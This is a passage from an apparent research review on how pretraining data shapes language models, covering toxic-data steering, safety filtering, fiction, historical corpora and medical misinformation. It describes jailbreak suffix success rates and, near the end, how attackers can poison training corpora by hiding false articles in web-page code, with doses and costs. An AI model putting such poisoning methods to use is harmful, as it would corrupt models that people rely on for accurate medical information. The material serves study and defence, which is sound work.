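Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran that test. They had a geometric reason to expect that it would work. A network represents many features of text, such as "this is French" or "this is an insult", as directions in the space of its activations. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and some must overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

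*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*.

A score of 0 means that the feature's direction is perpendicular to every other feature's, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another's. Entanglement makes a feature hard to detect, because a reading along its direction also picks up other features. It makes the feature hard to suppress because pushing the activations away from "insult" also pushes them away from any feature that shares that direction.

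To see how training data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with four dimensions on sequences that contained twelve features. Fitting twelve features into four dimensions means at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. When features from one source were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples from that source, those features became less entangled, approaching the average. So a concept that rarely appears in a corpus tends to share its direction with more common ones.

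Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same 20 billion or so tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4, which served as clean text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

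The models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxicity. Their general knowledge hardly changed. With the total amount of training text held equal, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, went from 31.2 percent with no 4chan to 32.8 percent when 4chan made up a fifth of the text. Probes also detected toxicity inside the model with 25 percent 4chan more accurately than inside the clean one, though only by about one percentage point on average. More of that model's attention heads (the units that draw on earlier words) became especially accurate detectors, which matters because steering works best when it changes only a few accurate heads.

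To reduce toxicity, the researchers steered 30 heads at three strengths while the model wrote. They also tried a polite instruction in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning (further training on sample answers) and preference training (further training to favour the better of two answers). The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote after prompts from Toxigen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

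| Treatment | Toxicity, clean corpus | Loss, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
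| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With every treatment it was less toxic, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference. Preference training is the most relevant treatment for a commercial developer because it is a common part of post-training. With it, the gain was large and the extra loss was tiny.

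The steering results overstate the advantage of the model trained with 4chan data, because steering at the same nominal strength damaged that model more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, which in the usual units means that it gave the actual next token only a little over half as much probability as before. It is fairer to compare its medium steering with the clean model's strong steering, where the losses are similar. On Toxigen, its toxicity score is still much lower, at 8.2 against 19.8. On a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, it scores 14.3 against the clean model's 13.3, so the advantage disappears. With lighter steering, it keeps a small advantage on that set.

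Adding more 4chan data helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity fell as the proportion rose to 10 percent and then climbed again, though it stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15 percent (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20 percent. This reversal did not appear in the tiny transformers. Perhaps the concept is already clear enough at these proportions, and further examples only strengthen the habit that post-training has to overcome. Li and colleagues recommend finding the best proportion by experiment.

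Another test used automatically generated strings designed to make the models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent of the time on the one trained with 4chan data.

Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on an equal amount of polite forum chat, so some of the benefit may come from informal conversation in general. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to falsehood is that toxicity usually shows in the choice of words, while a false claim about a vaccine trial can use the same words as a true one. Ying and colleagues found that steering along a general truth direction made answers slightly worse, which is another reason for doubt. 4chan also has plenty of conspiracy theories, but Li and colleagues did not test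 whether their models had come to believe any.

### Safe text alone, and rewritten text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) removed unsafe text from the training data and then put it back in altered form. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. After the usual post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, nearly all the models refused such requests. Even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often each one complied with harmful requests.

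The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests. The model trained only on pages with a score of 0, which excluded everything unsafe, complied with 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But the five-point gap is between two training runs and could be partly due to chance.

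Rewriting helped more. When another language model rewrote the mildly unsafe pages (scores 1 to 3) as lessons, podcasts or family conversations that explained why the subject was sensitive, compliance fell to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request drawn from the worst pages lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding short essays on the ethics of such requests lowered it to 20 percent. These results came before the researchers attached warning tags to unsafe text.

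Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks a serious loss of factual knowledge, but their results don't show one. The average over nine standard benchmarks was 42.7 percent with safe text alone and 42.8 percent with everything. Rewriting may threaten factual knowledge more. It raised the average to 43.5 percent but lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 35.2 to 33.0 percent. One published example suggests why. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, while the rewritten version opens with a child asking about a postcard "from a long time ago" and omits the city and year. Anyone who rewrote false text to add context would face the same problem, because a model needs the particulars of a false belief to recognise it later.

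### Removing a narrow body of knowledge

These experiments seem to favour keeping bad text in some form, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for dangerous scientific knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on certain hazardous topics in biology. One version of the filter removed documents using a list of keywords alone, while another had a trained classifier review some of the documents the keywords caught. The keyword-only version was stricter and removed about 8 percent of the documents.

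The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and performed as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail after a few hundred steps of training meant to undo them.

Filtering did not affect the models' ability to use the removed information when it was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models answered well. A separate safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the chosen topic, prevented models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

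This ability to use information in the prompt could be an advantage when dealing with falsehoods. A model that had never read about a conspiracy theory could look it up when a user mentioned it and then discuss it competently. But the model would have to recognize that it needed to look it up, and a user who pasted in a believer's pamphlet would give it the claims without the rebuttals.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents in two ways, once with errors that a non-expert would not notice and once with radical changes, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering. It often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics, perhaps because even false text about biology helped them guess answers on a multiple-choice test.

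The researchers also suspect that their documents did not form a consistent picture, since each was rewritten separately. Krestnikov's networks showed a similar pattern, in which errors competed well with the truth if they followed a single rule but poorly if they were scattered. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what an organised body of disinformation would do.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that token-level filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either hid individual medical tokens or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing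 power. When they dropped whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was only about a 30th. Token-level filtering would allow a developer to remove one false sentence from an otherwise accurate article, but it would also remove the sentence in a fact-check that states the claim before refuting it.

Their result on refusals is a counterexample to the idea that a model must know bad material to handle it. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering generalised the refusal better than the unfiltered model. This is probably because a model only has to recognise that a question is medical to refuse it, whereas it needs medical knowledge to correct a patient who has misunderstood a diagnosis.

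### Knowledge, tendencies and conspiracy theories

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because filtering should work well on knowledge but poorly on tendencies. Precise knowledge of a specialised subject comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from ordinary text almost anywhere. They also tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by further training.

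They present this as speculation, and it rests on loosely comparing experiments that used models of different sizes, different filters and different tests. Nobody has filtered for knowledge and for a tendency in the same experiment. But research on adding text fits the proposal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding machine-written documents to the pretraining data improved a model's later tendencies, with little effect on its general abilities and no obvious need to filter the rest of the data.

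Filtering could remove some parts of a conspiracy theory more easily than others. The claim that the moon landings took place in a studio comes with detailed knowledge of which photographs believers point to, what they say about the flag and the shadows, and which answers they have already heard. Filtering could remove most of that knowledge. Believing the theory also involves tendencies, such as distrusting official accounts, treating missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. These tendencies appear in text on every subject, so a filter for moon-landing pages would barely reduce them.

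If the proposal is right, filtering would usefully stop a model from bringing up the theory unprompted, because the model would never have seen it. But if a believer explained the theory in the prompt, the model would understand it well enough to go along with it. It would still have any tendency to agree that it had picked up, and it would lack the details it needed to argue back.

Whether a filter can remove knowledge of a conspiracy theory also depends on how common the theory is. A filter can plausibly find nearly every page about an obscure hoax. But the theory that the moon landings were faked appears in jokes, films, news reports and physics lessons, so a filter that removed all knowledge of it would also have to remove a lot of other material.

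Maini and colleagues' scoring instructions show how a safety filter can determine what a model learns about falsehoods without anyone having considered the question. They list conspiracy theories beside extremist beliefs as "clearly unsafe", with a score of 4. Pages with that score become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. A model trained on them may learn to refuse to discuss conspiracy theories, which would be of little use to someone who sincerely wanted to know about the shadows.

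### What filters remove by accident

Filters for harmful content have trouble telling a page that promotes something from a page that discusses it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a filter to make this distinction. One of their five categories covers misinformation, conspiracy theories and similar material. Given detailed instructions, the language model GPT-4 Omni found only 57 percent of the pages that experts had marked as promoting such material, compared with 87 percent for sexual content. A fifth of the pages it flagged in the misinformation category did not belong there. The test included only 50 pages that promoted material in this category, but the difference in detection rates between misinformation and sexual content is large.

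When Mendu and colleagues trained a smaller classifier to do the job, most of the pages it wrongly flagged reported an incident or a statement without endorsing it. Applied to falsehood, a filter with these faults would leave in many asserted falsehoods and remove some accurate reports of them, which is nearly the opposite of what curated-only training requires. In the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, 3.4 to 10.6 percent of pages discussed harmful subjects and 2.1 to 4.1 percent promoted harm, so a filter that ignored the distinction would remove more discussion than promotion.

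Maini and colleagues found some stranger mistakes while choosing a language model to score how unsafe pages were. One model gave a 4 for self-harm and radiation to a student's article about robotic sunglasses, which opened with a joke about the sun. Another labeled a regional climate forecast "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity", and a third flagged Christmas worksheets for kindergartens as illegal activity. The researchers chose a better model, but combined it with a second classifier and kept the higher of the two scores, which catches more unsafe pages but also causes more false alarms.

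Filters also change which people a corpus mentions. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and counted mentions of people. A widely used list of banned words removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. For people from minorities and formerly colonised countries, the figures were 3 percent for women and 1.6 percent for men. Quality filters removed far more, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. One cut about 45 percent of the mentions of Western men and 33 percent of those of Western women. The paper also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones include less information about filtering than earlier ones did, so outsiders often can't tell what was left out of a model's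 training data.

Quality filters mostly measure style rather than truth. Longpre and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the filter described for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The analysis found that the filter's scores correlated with the wealth of the area a text came from, but not with the text's factual accuracy.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an ablation that filters a pretraining corpus by factual accuracy. The closest substitute is a fine-tuning study, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which compared two ways of removing doubtful claims from a model's training examples. One kept only claims that reference documents supported. The other used the model's internal estimate of what was true, and left in some claims that the documents didn't support. The second set was less accurate, but the model trained on it wrote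 more accurately. A possible reason is that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned, even true ones, teaches it to state other things it hasn't learned. The result may not carry over to pretraining, where a model acquires most of its facts.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones. The comparison shows the effect of adding falsehoods, but not what a model loses when someone removes the falsehoods already in its corpus.

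Filtering by accuracy may matter less as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough passes over the data, predicted good text best when trained on the unfiltered sample. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough network can process bad text in parts of itself that don't interfere with the rest. For all of Common Crawl, they estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice at about 2,000 times the computing used in the largest training run they cite.

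They say that false text that looks like good text is a likely exception, and they expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents gave it. In their own results, the benefit of the shuffled documents vanished for the first word of a text, where no earlier words indicate whether the document is shuffled. Similarly, a well-written falsehood can run from start to finish without anything in the text indicating that it is false.

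Mohri and colleagues doubt that Common Crawl contains much false information. They took exam questions in astronomy, college biology, medical genetics and world religions, searched for documents with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In the other subjects, supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one. But few people have a motive to mislead others about these subjects. The ratio might be very different for vaccine safety or a disputed election.

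A direct test would start with one web corpus in which annotators had marked every false claim as asserted or reported. Researchers would then train the same model on at least four versions of the corpus.

| Version | Asserted falsehoods | Reported falsehoods | Accurate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Curated | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| No mention | Removed | Removed | Kept |
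| Control | Kept | Kept | Some removed, to match the curated version in size, topic and style |

The control is needed because Longpre and colleagues' filtered corpora were also smaller, which leaves their results in doubt. Comparing the curated version with the one that never mentions falsehoods would show whether reports of falsehoods are enough for a model to learn what people wrongly believe. All the models should then go through identical post-training, since Li and colleagues' ranking of clean and toxic corpora reversed at that stage. The researchers should also vary the amount of falsehood, as Li and colleagues varied the amount of 4chan data, and track scattered errors separately from organised ones.

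Besides factual questions, the tests should check whether each model recognises a false claim, can explain why people believe it, and gives a misinformed person a useful answer. They should also check whether the model relies on the claim in other tasks, because Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can answer a factual question correctly and still make decisions that reflect the false claim.

Labeling the training text would be harder than getting enough computing power. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Models that small know few facts, so a convincing experiment would need models closer in size to those O'Brien and colleagues used, which a large laboratory could easily train. Labeling would mean judging the truth of claims across billions of words, and GPT-4 Omni missed 43 percent of the pages that promoted misinformation and similar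 material. Rathi and Radford showed that a poor classifier can still remove a subject if it is set to flag more text, but here that setting would also remove the accurate reports that the curated version is supposed to keep.

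## Models trained without fiction or on reference text alone

A developer who wanted to remove falsehoods could start with novels, since most of what they recount never happened. This would be a large cut, as about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's Llama were fiction, according to a count by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* cited in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026).

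Novelists aren't trying to deceive anyone, and a novel can be accurate about things other than its plot. Roland and So draw on the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher, who argued that a character's name refers to nobody in particular but still suggests a region, a class and a family history. People of that kind exist even though the character is invented. Removing fiction from the training data might therefore remove some information about people, while keeping it risks the model treating invented events as real.

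### What novels add to an encyclopedia

To see what fiction contributes, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, rather than by predicting the next word. One copy trained on 2 billion words from Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words from Wikipedia and 500 million from novels on Smashwords, a site for self-published books.

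The researchers then hid words, one at a time, in Wikipedia articles that neither copy had been trained on. The Wikipedia model predicted 65 percent of the hidden words correctly, and the model with novels predicted 63 percent. On novels that neither had been trained on, the Wikipedia model predicted 54 percent correctly and the model with novels 66 percent.

Even in the Wikipedia articles, the model trained with novels was better at a few dozen words. Most relate to people and conversation, such as "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "asks", "could" and "would". A few, such as "scorer" and the pound sign, have no obvious link to fiction. The same model was worse at first names, including Michelle and Ronnie.

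Roland and So point out that a name seems to refer to someone outside the text, while a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced. They conclude that fiction taught the model to keep track of people through a passage. They also connect words like "could" and "something" with characters who discuss what might happen.

Roland and So found that a model trained on novels did better where a pronoun was hidden and worse where a name was. This may simply be because novels are full of pronouns, so the model guesses them more often. The comparison scores each word only where it is the right answer, so guessing pronouns more often would raise the model's score on pronouns and lower it on names. A better test would be whether the model chooses the right pronoun in a passage about several people.

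They also had each model generate fifty sentences. The Wikipedia model's were about elections, nesting birds and chart positions. About half of the other model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. This output leans strongly towards fiction, given that only a quarter of the model's training text came from novels, although the generation method favours common words.

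A model can write about what characters believe without being able to work out what a character wrongly believes, and testing that ability requires a false-belief task. BERT is also old and tiny by current standards. Roland and So did not train a third copy on 500 million words of real conversation, such as interviews or court transcripts, so the benefit of training on fiction may come from its dialogue rather than from its being invented. A modern model trained on billions of forum posts might lose much less if its developer removed the novels.

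### Fiction and exam scores

An earlier and much larger experiment seemed to favour leaving fiction out. Norway's National Library and two universities ran it because the culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors whose books train language models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words, without copyrighted books. They then continued training copies of it on different collections and tested the copies on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills.

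Adding fiction lowered the total score by 1.40 percent, while adding nonfiction books raised it by 3.22 percent and adding newspapers by 6.37 percent. The effects on individual skills were more mixed.

| Skill | Base model | With fiction | With nonfiction | With newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
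| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

The total is the sum of the nine skill scores, so the result depends largely on which skills were chosen. Nonfiction raised the total by 13.4 points, but it gained 14.2 points on Norwegian language, which covers commas, grammatical corrections and idioms. Without that skill, nonfiction would have slightly lowered the total too, though by much less than fiction. Fiction did better than nonfiction on reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. It also gave the best score for variation and readability, 7.83 percent above the base model.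 But that score partly measures sentence length and the share of long words, so some of the gain may only mean that the model wrote shorter sentences, as novelists often do.

The score for fairness and truthfulness is the most relevant to falsehood, because it includes a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Fiction and newspapers each lowered the score by 5.5 points. Since newspapers mostly report real events, the drop from fiction is weak evidence that the model had started to believe things it learned from novels. The score also includes a test of social bias, so either test could have caused the drop.

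The design has other limits. The base model had already trained on out-of-copyright books, including some fiction, so the study tested the effect of adding more. Each copy trained on the same amount of text, but the fiction collection was less than half the size of the nonfiction one, so the model went through the fiction more than twice as often. None of the tasks required following a plot or writing a story, and de la Rosa and colleagues say that judging fiction's contribution will require new tests of that kind.

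These results don't contradict Roland and So's, because a model can get better at predicting how people talk while getting slightly worse at an exam, and few exams test what novels describe well.

### Whether a model takes invented events for fact

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models absorb invented events as facts. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events, with made-up people and places but no science fiction or fantasy. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured list of facts, then documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The researchers mixed these documents into ordinary web text, at 5 percent of the total, and used the mixture to train existing Llama and Gemma models further.

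They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about the events, using only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents. The models had not trained on any of the questions, but their accuracy rose, and larger models improved more. Training on web text alone did not raise accuracy.

The models learned least from the fact lists, even though they came close to memorising them, and most from the varied documents. This may be partly because there were far fewer lists, so the models saw each one many more times. But the result fits earlier findings that models learn a fact better when they see it in many different wordings. A hoax that spreads through news sites, blogs and social media is worded in many ways, while a fact-checker's database entry usually isn't.

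Only part of the improvement came from learning facts. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues held back all the documents about some events, accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much. The models had apparently learned what sort of detail GPT-4o tends to invent, which helps in picking the most likely of four answers. The researchers could not separate this effect from that of learning facts.

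Despite the name, these documents resemble misinformation more than novels, because nothing in them indicates that the events are invented. The events also don't conflict with anything the models had already learned. The experiment shows that a model can pick up invented details from text that looks like reporting, but not that it would do so from a novel. Novels have many cues that news reports lack, including the long dialogues and private thoughts in the BERT model's sentences. But those cues may not be enough for a model to separate fiction from fact, since Ying and colleagues' truth probes treated facts about Frodo like facts about the real world.

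A direct test would be to present the same invented events in novels and in news reports, train one model on the novels and another on the reports, and ask both models whether the events happened. A realistic novel about a bank robbery in Leeds would be a harder case than *The Lord of the Rings*.

### Rewriting an encyclopedia

Some developers have excluded much more than novels. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Pleias and several European universities, describes models trained from scratch on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that other language models wrote. Nearly all of its factual content comes from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, most of which Wikipedia's editors list as vital. Few existing models come closer to being trained only on curated text.

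The researchers built the corpus from short sections of these articles. One model wrote questions about each section, varying the difficulty, style and supposed user. Another model wrote an answer and the reasoning behind it, using that section and a related one. The models produced about a hundred such examples per section. A fifth of the questions were absurd, ambiguous or not answerable as asked, so they called for something other than a confident answer. Models trained on the corpus could follow instructions without separate post-training.

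The researchers compared a 600-million-parameter SYNTH model with two others of the same design. One had trained only on English Wikipedia, going through it about 17 times, and the other on educational PDF documents. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so both received some post-training on conversations and exam questions.

| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
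|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |

Guessing would give about 25 percent on the multiple-choice tests, so the Wikipedia model had learned almost nothing that they measured. SYNTH's facts also came mostly from Wikipedia, so the difference must be largely due to the form of the text, since SYNTH consists of questions, reasoning and answers, and the tests consist of questions. Accurate text is evidently not enough to make a small model useful. But the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of falsehoods, because all three corpora were curated to some degree.

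A more relevant comparison is Qwen3-0.6B, a model of about the same size trained on some 36 trillion tokens, over 200 times as much text. It scored 4.7 points higher on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points higher on the open-ended ones. The SYNTH models fell well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

Most of the tests measured factual knowledge in subjects from medicine to finance, but TruthfulQA measured how well the models avoided common misconceptions. The SYNTH models equalled or beat Qwen on it, so a model trained on curated text can avoid such misconceptions about as well as a web-trained model of its size. The reasoning in SYNTH contributed to this result, as well as the accuracy of its text. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the same questions and answers, the TruthfulQA score fell from 42.6 to 33.5 percent. They trained only one model each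 way, so chance may explain some of the drop.

But TruthfulQA doesn't measure whether a model knows that people hold a misconception, or why they hold it. None of the 30 tests measured whether a model could tell what a misinformed user believed or whether someone was trying to deceive it, so they could not detect most of what a model might lose by training only on curated text.

The researchers tested how the models handle unfamiliar subjects, which matters when a user brings up a conspiracy theory missing from the training data. They asked their largest SYNTH model, with 13 billion parameters, about 600 subjects that had no article in its source material. It declined to answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for subjects that had an article. A web-trained model called OLMoE declined only 7 percent of the time. When the SYNTH model did answer about an unfamiliar subject,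 62 percent of its checkable claims were correct, against 82 percent for familiar ones. OLMoE stayed at 81 percent, presumably because the web covers most of the 600 subjects. Declining to answer is better than inventing an answer, but it's not much help to someone who wants to know whether a rumour is true.

SYNTH is also less isolated from the web than it seems. The smaller models that produced the corpus had trained on web text, and they learned how to produce it from examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model needs some idea of what people get wrong to write a plausible absurd question, so some knowledge of human error probably passed into the corpus. The corpus also includes some creative writing. The researchers acknowledge that without web text they had to engineer many behaviours, including refusal, that a model might otherwise learn from ordinary data. The developers of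 Microsoft's earlier Phi models began with mostly synthetic textbooks and later put selected web pages back in.

### Text that was right in its day

SYNTH's researchers could rely on an encyclopedia that is mostly right by current standards. Models trained only on old text are real counterparts to the model Stacia Wilson imagined, which recommends cigarettes.

The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They warn that it reflects the culture and values of those texts. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reproduces a sample exchange in which talkie explains how a gentleman should send up his card when visiting a lady,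 and how often he may call in winter. The advice sounds like any assistant's answer and gives no sign that the custom has died out.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model trained on British texts from 1800 to 1875 preserved the period's prejudices about empire and gender. Given the word "telephone", that model makes up a meaning from ideas available to the Victorians. The imagined model that interpreted a question about vaccine chips as one about barcodes would be making the same kind of mistake.

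*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study of historical patents and scientific writing, notes that early texts treated phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, as an ordinary scientific concept. Nothing in those texts would lead a model trained on them to treat phlogiston differently from oxygen. The study used a model trained on historical text to follow the old reasoning, on the expectation that a model trained on modern text would place phlogiston far from other scientific terms. If that expectation is right, training on later writing about a discredited idea teaches a model to distinguish it from accepted science, but makes the model worse at representing how the idea once related to other scientific concepts.

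The main tests of these models measured general knowledge and recall of events, not belief in outdated science. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a twin model trained on modern web text. Talkie knew less, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Errors from the period could explain some of the rest, but the researchers suspect badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects. No one filtered these corpora for truth, even by the standards of the time. Filtering by those standards would have removed quack remedies but kept the errors in the best journals.

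The choice of test matters here as much as it did in Norway. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. When they rewrote the scenes in period style, with biscuits baked at the hearth instead of cookies, their model's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent.

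Luo and colleagues' model also shows how hard it is to keep anything out of a corpus completely. They only had to exclude text by date, which is much easier to check than truth. The model still learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library records dated some journals by their first issue, which let in later issues. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany.

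A developer who wants a model to understand past beliefs could instead train it on everything and ask it to answer as a Victorian would. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, and *TimeCapsule* compares the results to costume drama, in which characters with old-fashioned speech hold modern opinions. This is a serious fault for a historian trying to simulate the past, but a much smaller one for an assistant, which should keep its modern knowledge while it explains an old belief. The fault matters for an assistant when its explanation makes the believers sound more modern, or more foolish, than they were.

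## What unmarked misinformation and propaganda do to a model

The errors in old newspapers and journals got into those corpora by accident, but some people publish falsehoods on today's web on purpose, in confident prose that gives a model no sign they are false. Experiments with this kind of text provide the strongest evidence for training only on curated text.

### Two thousand articles about vaccines

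Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues at New York University ran the best-known experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write 150,000 articles of medical misinformation, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a New Scientist article. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took 24 hours. The researchers added some of the articles to the Pile, which contains a large collection of genuine medical papers, and trained language models on the result. They also showed how an attacker could get such articles into a real corpus. The attacker can hide the text in a web page's code, where visitors don't see it but the programs that gather training data may collect it, according to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre.

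Each of the 60 medical topics in the study appears in The Pile more than 200,000 times on average, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. Replacing even half a percent of those mentions would be a lot of work for an attacker, so the researchers looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect, but found no lower limit. When vaccine misinformation made up 0.01 percent of the training text, over 10 percent of answers contained wrong information. At 0.001 percent, over 7 percent of answers were harmful.

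So a dose ten times smaller reduced the harmful answers by only about a third. Either the first few false articles cause most of the harm, or the models would have given some harmful answers anyway. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the 0.001 percent dose increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts (prompts written to draw out bad behaviour) by 4.8 percent. This could mean 4.8 percentage points, which would be serious, or 4.8 percent more than a small starting rate, which would hardly be noticeable.

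The researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The same share of a larger corpus takes more articles.

| Corpus | Total tokens | 0.001 percent of it | Articles of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine experiment | 100 billion | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 20 million | 40,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 360 million | 720,000 |

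The NYU team estimated the Llama 2 figure but did not test it. They put the cost of the articles at under $100. The last row extends the same arithmetic. Even 720,000 articles would take only about five days to write at the speed of the original experiment.

False articles make up a larger share of the text on their own subject than of the training data as a whole. If vaccines were a typical topic with 200,000 mentions, 2,000 false articles would account for about 1 percent of the mentions, or more if each article mentioned vaccines several times.

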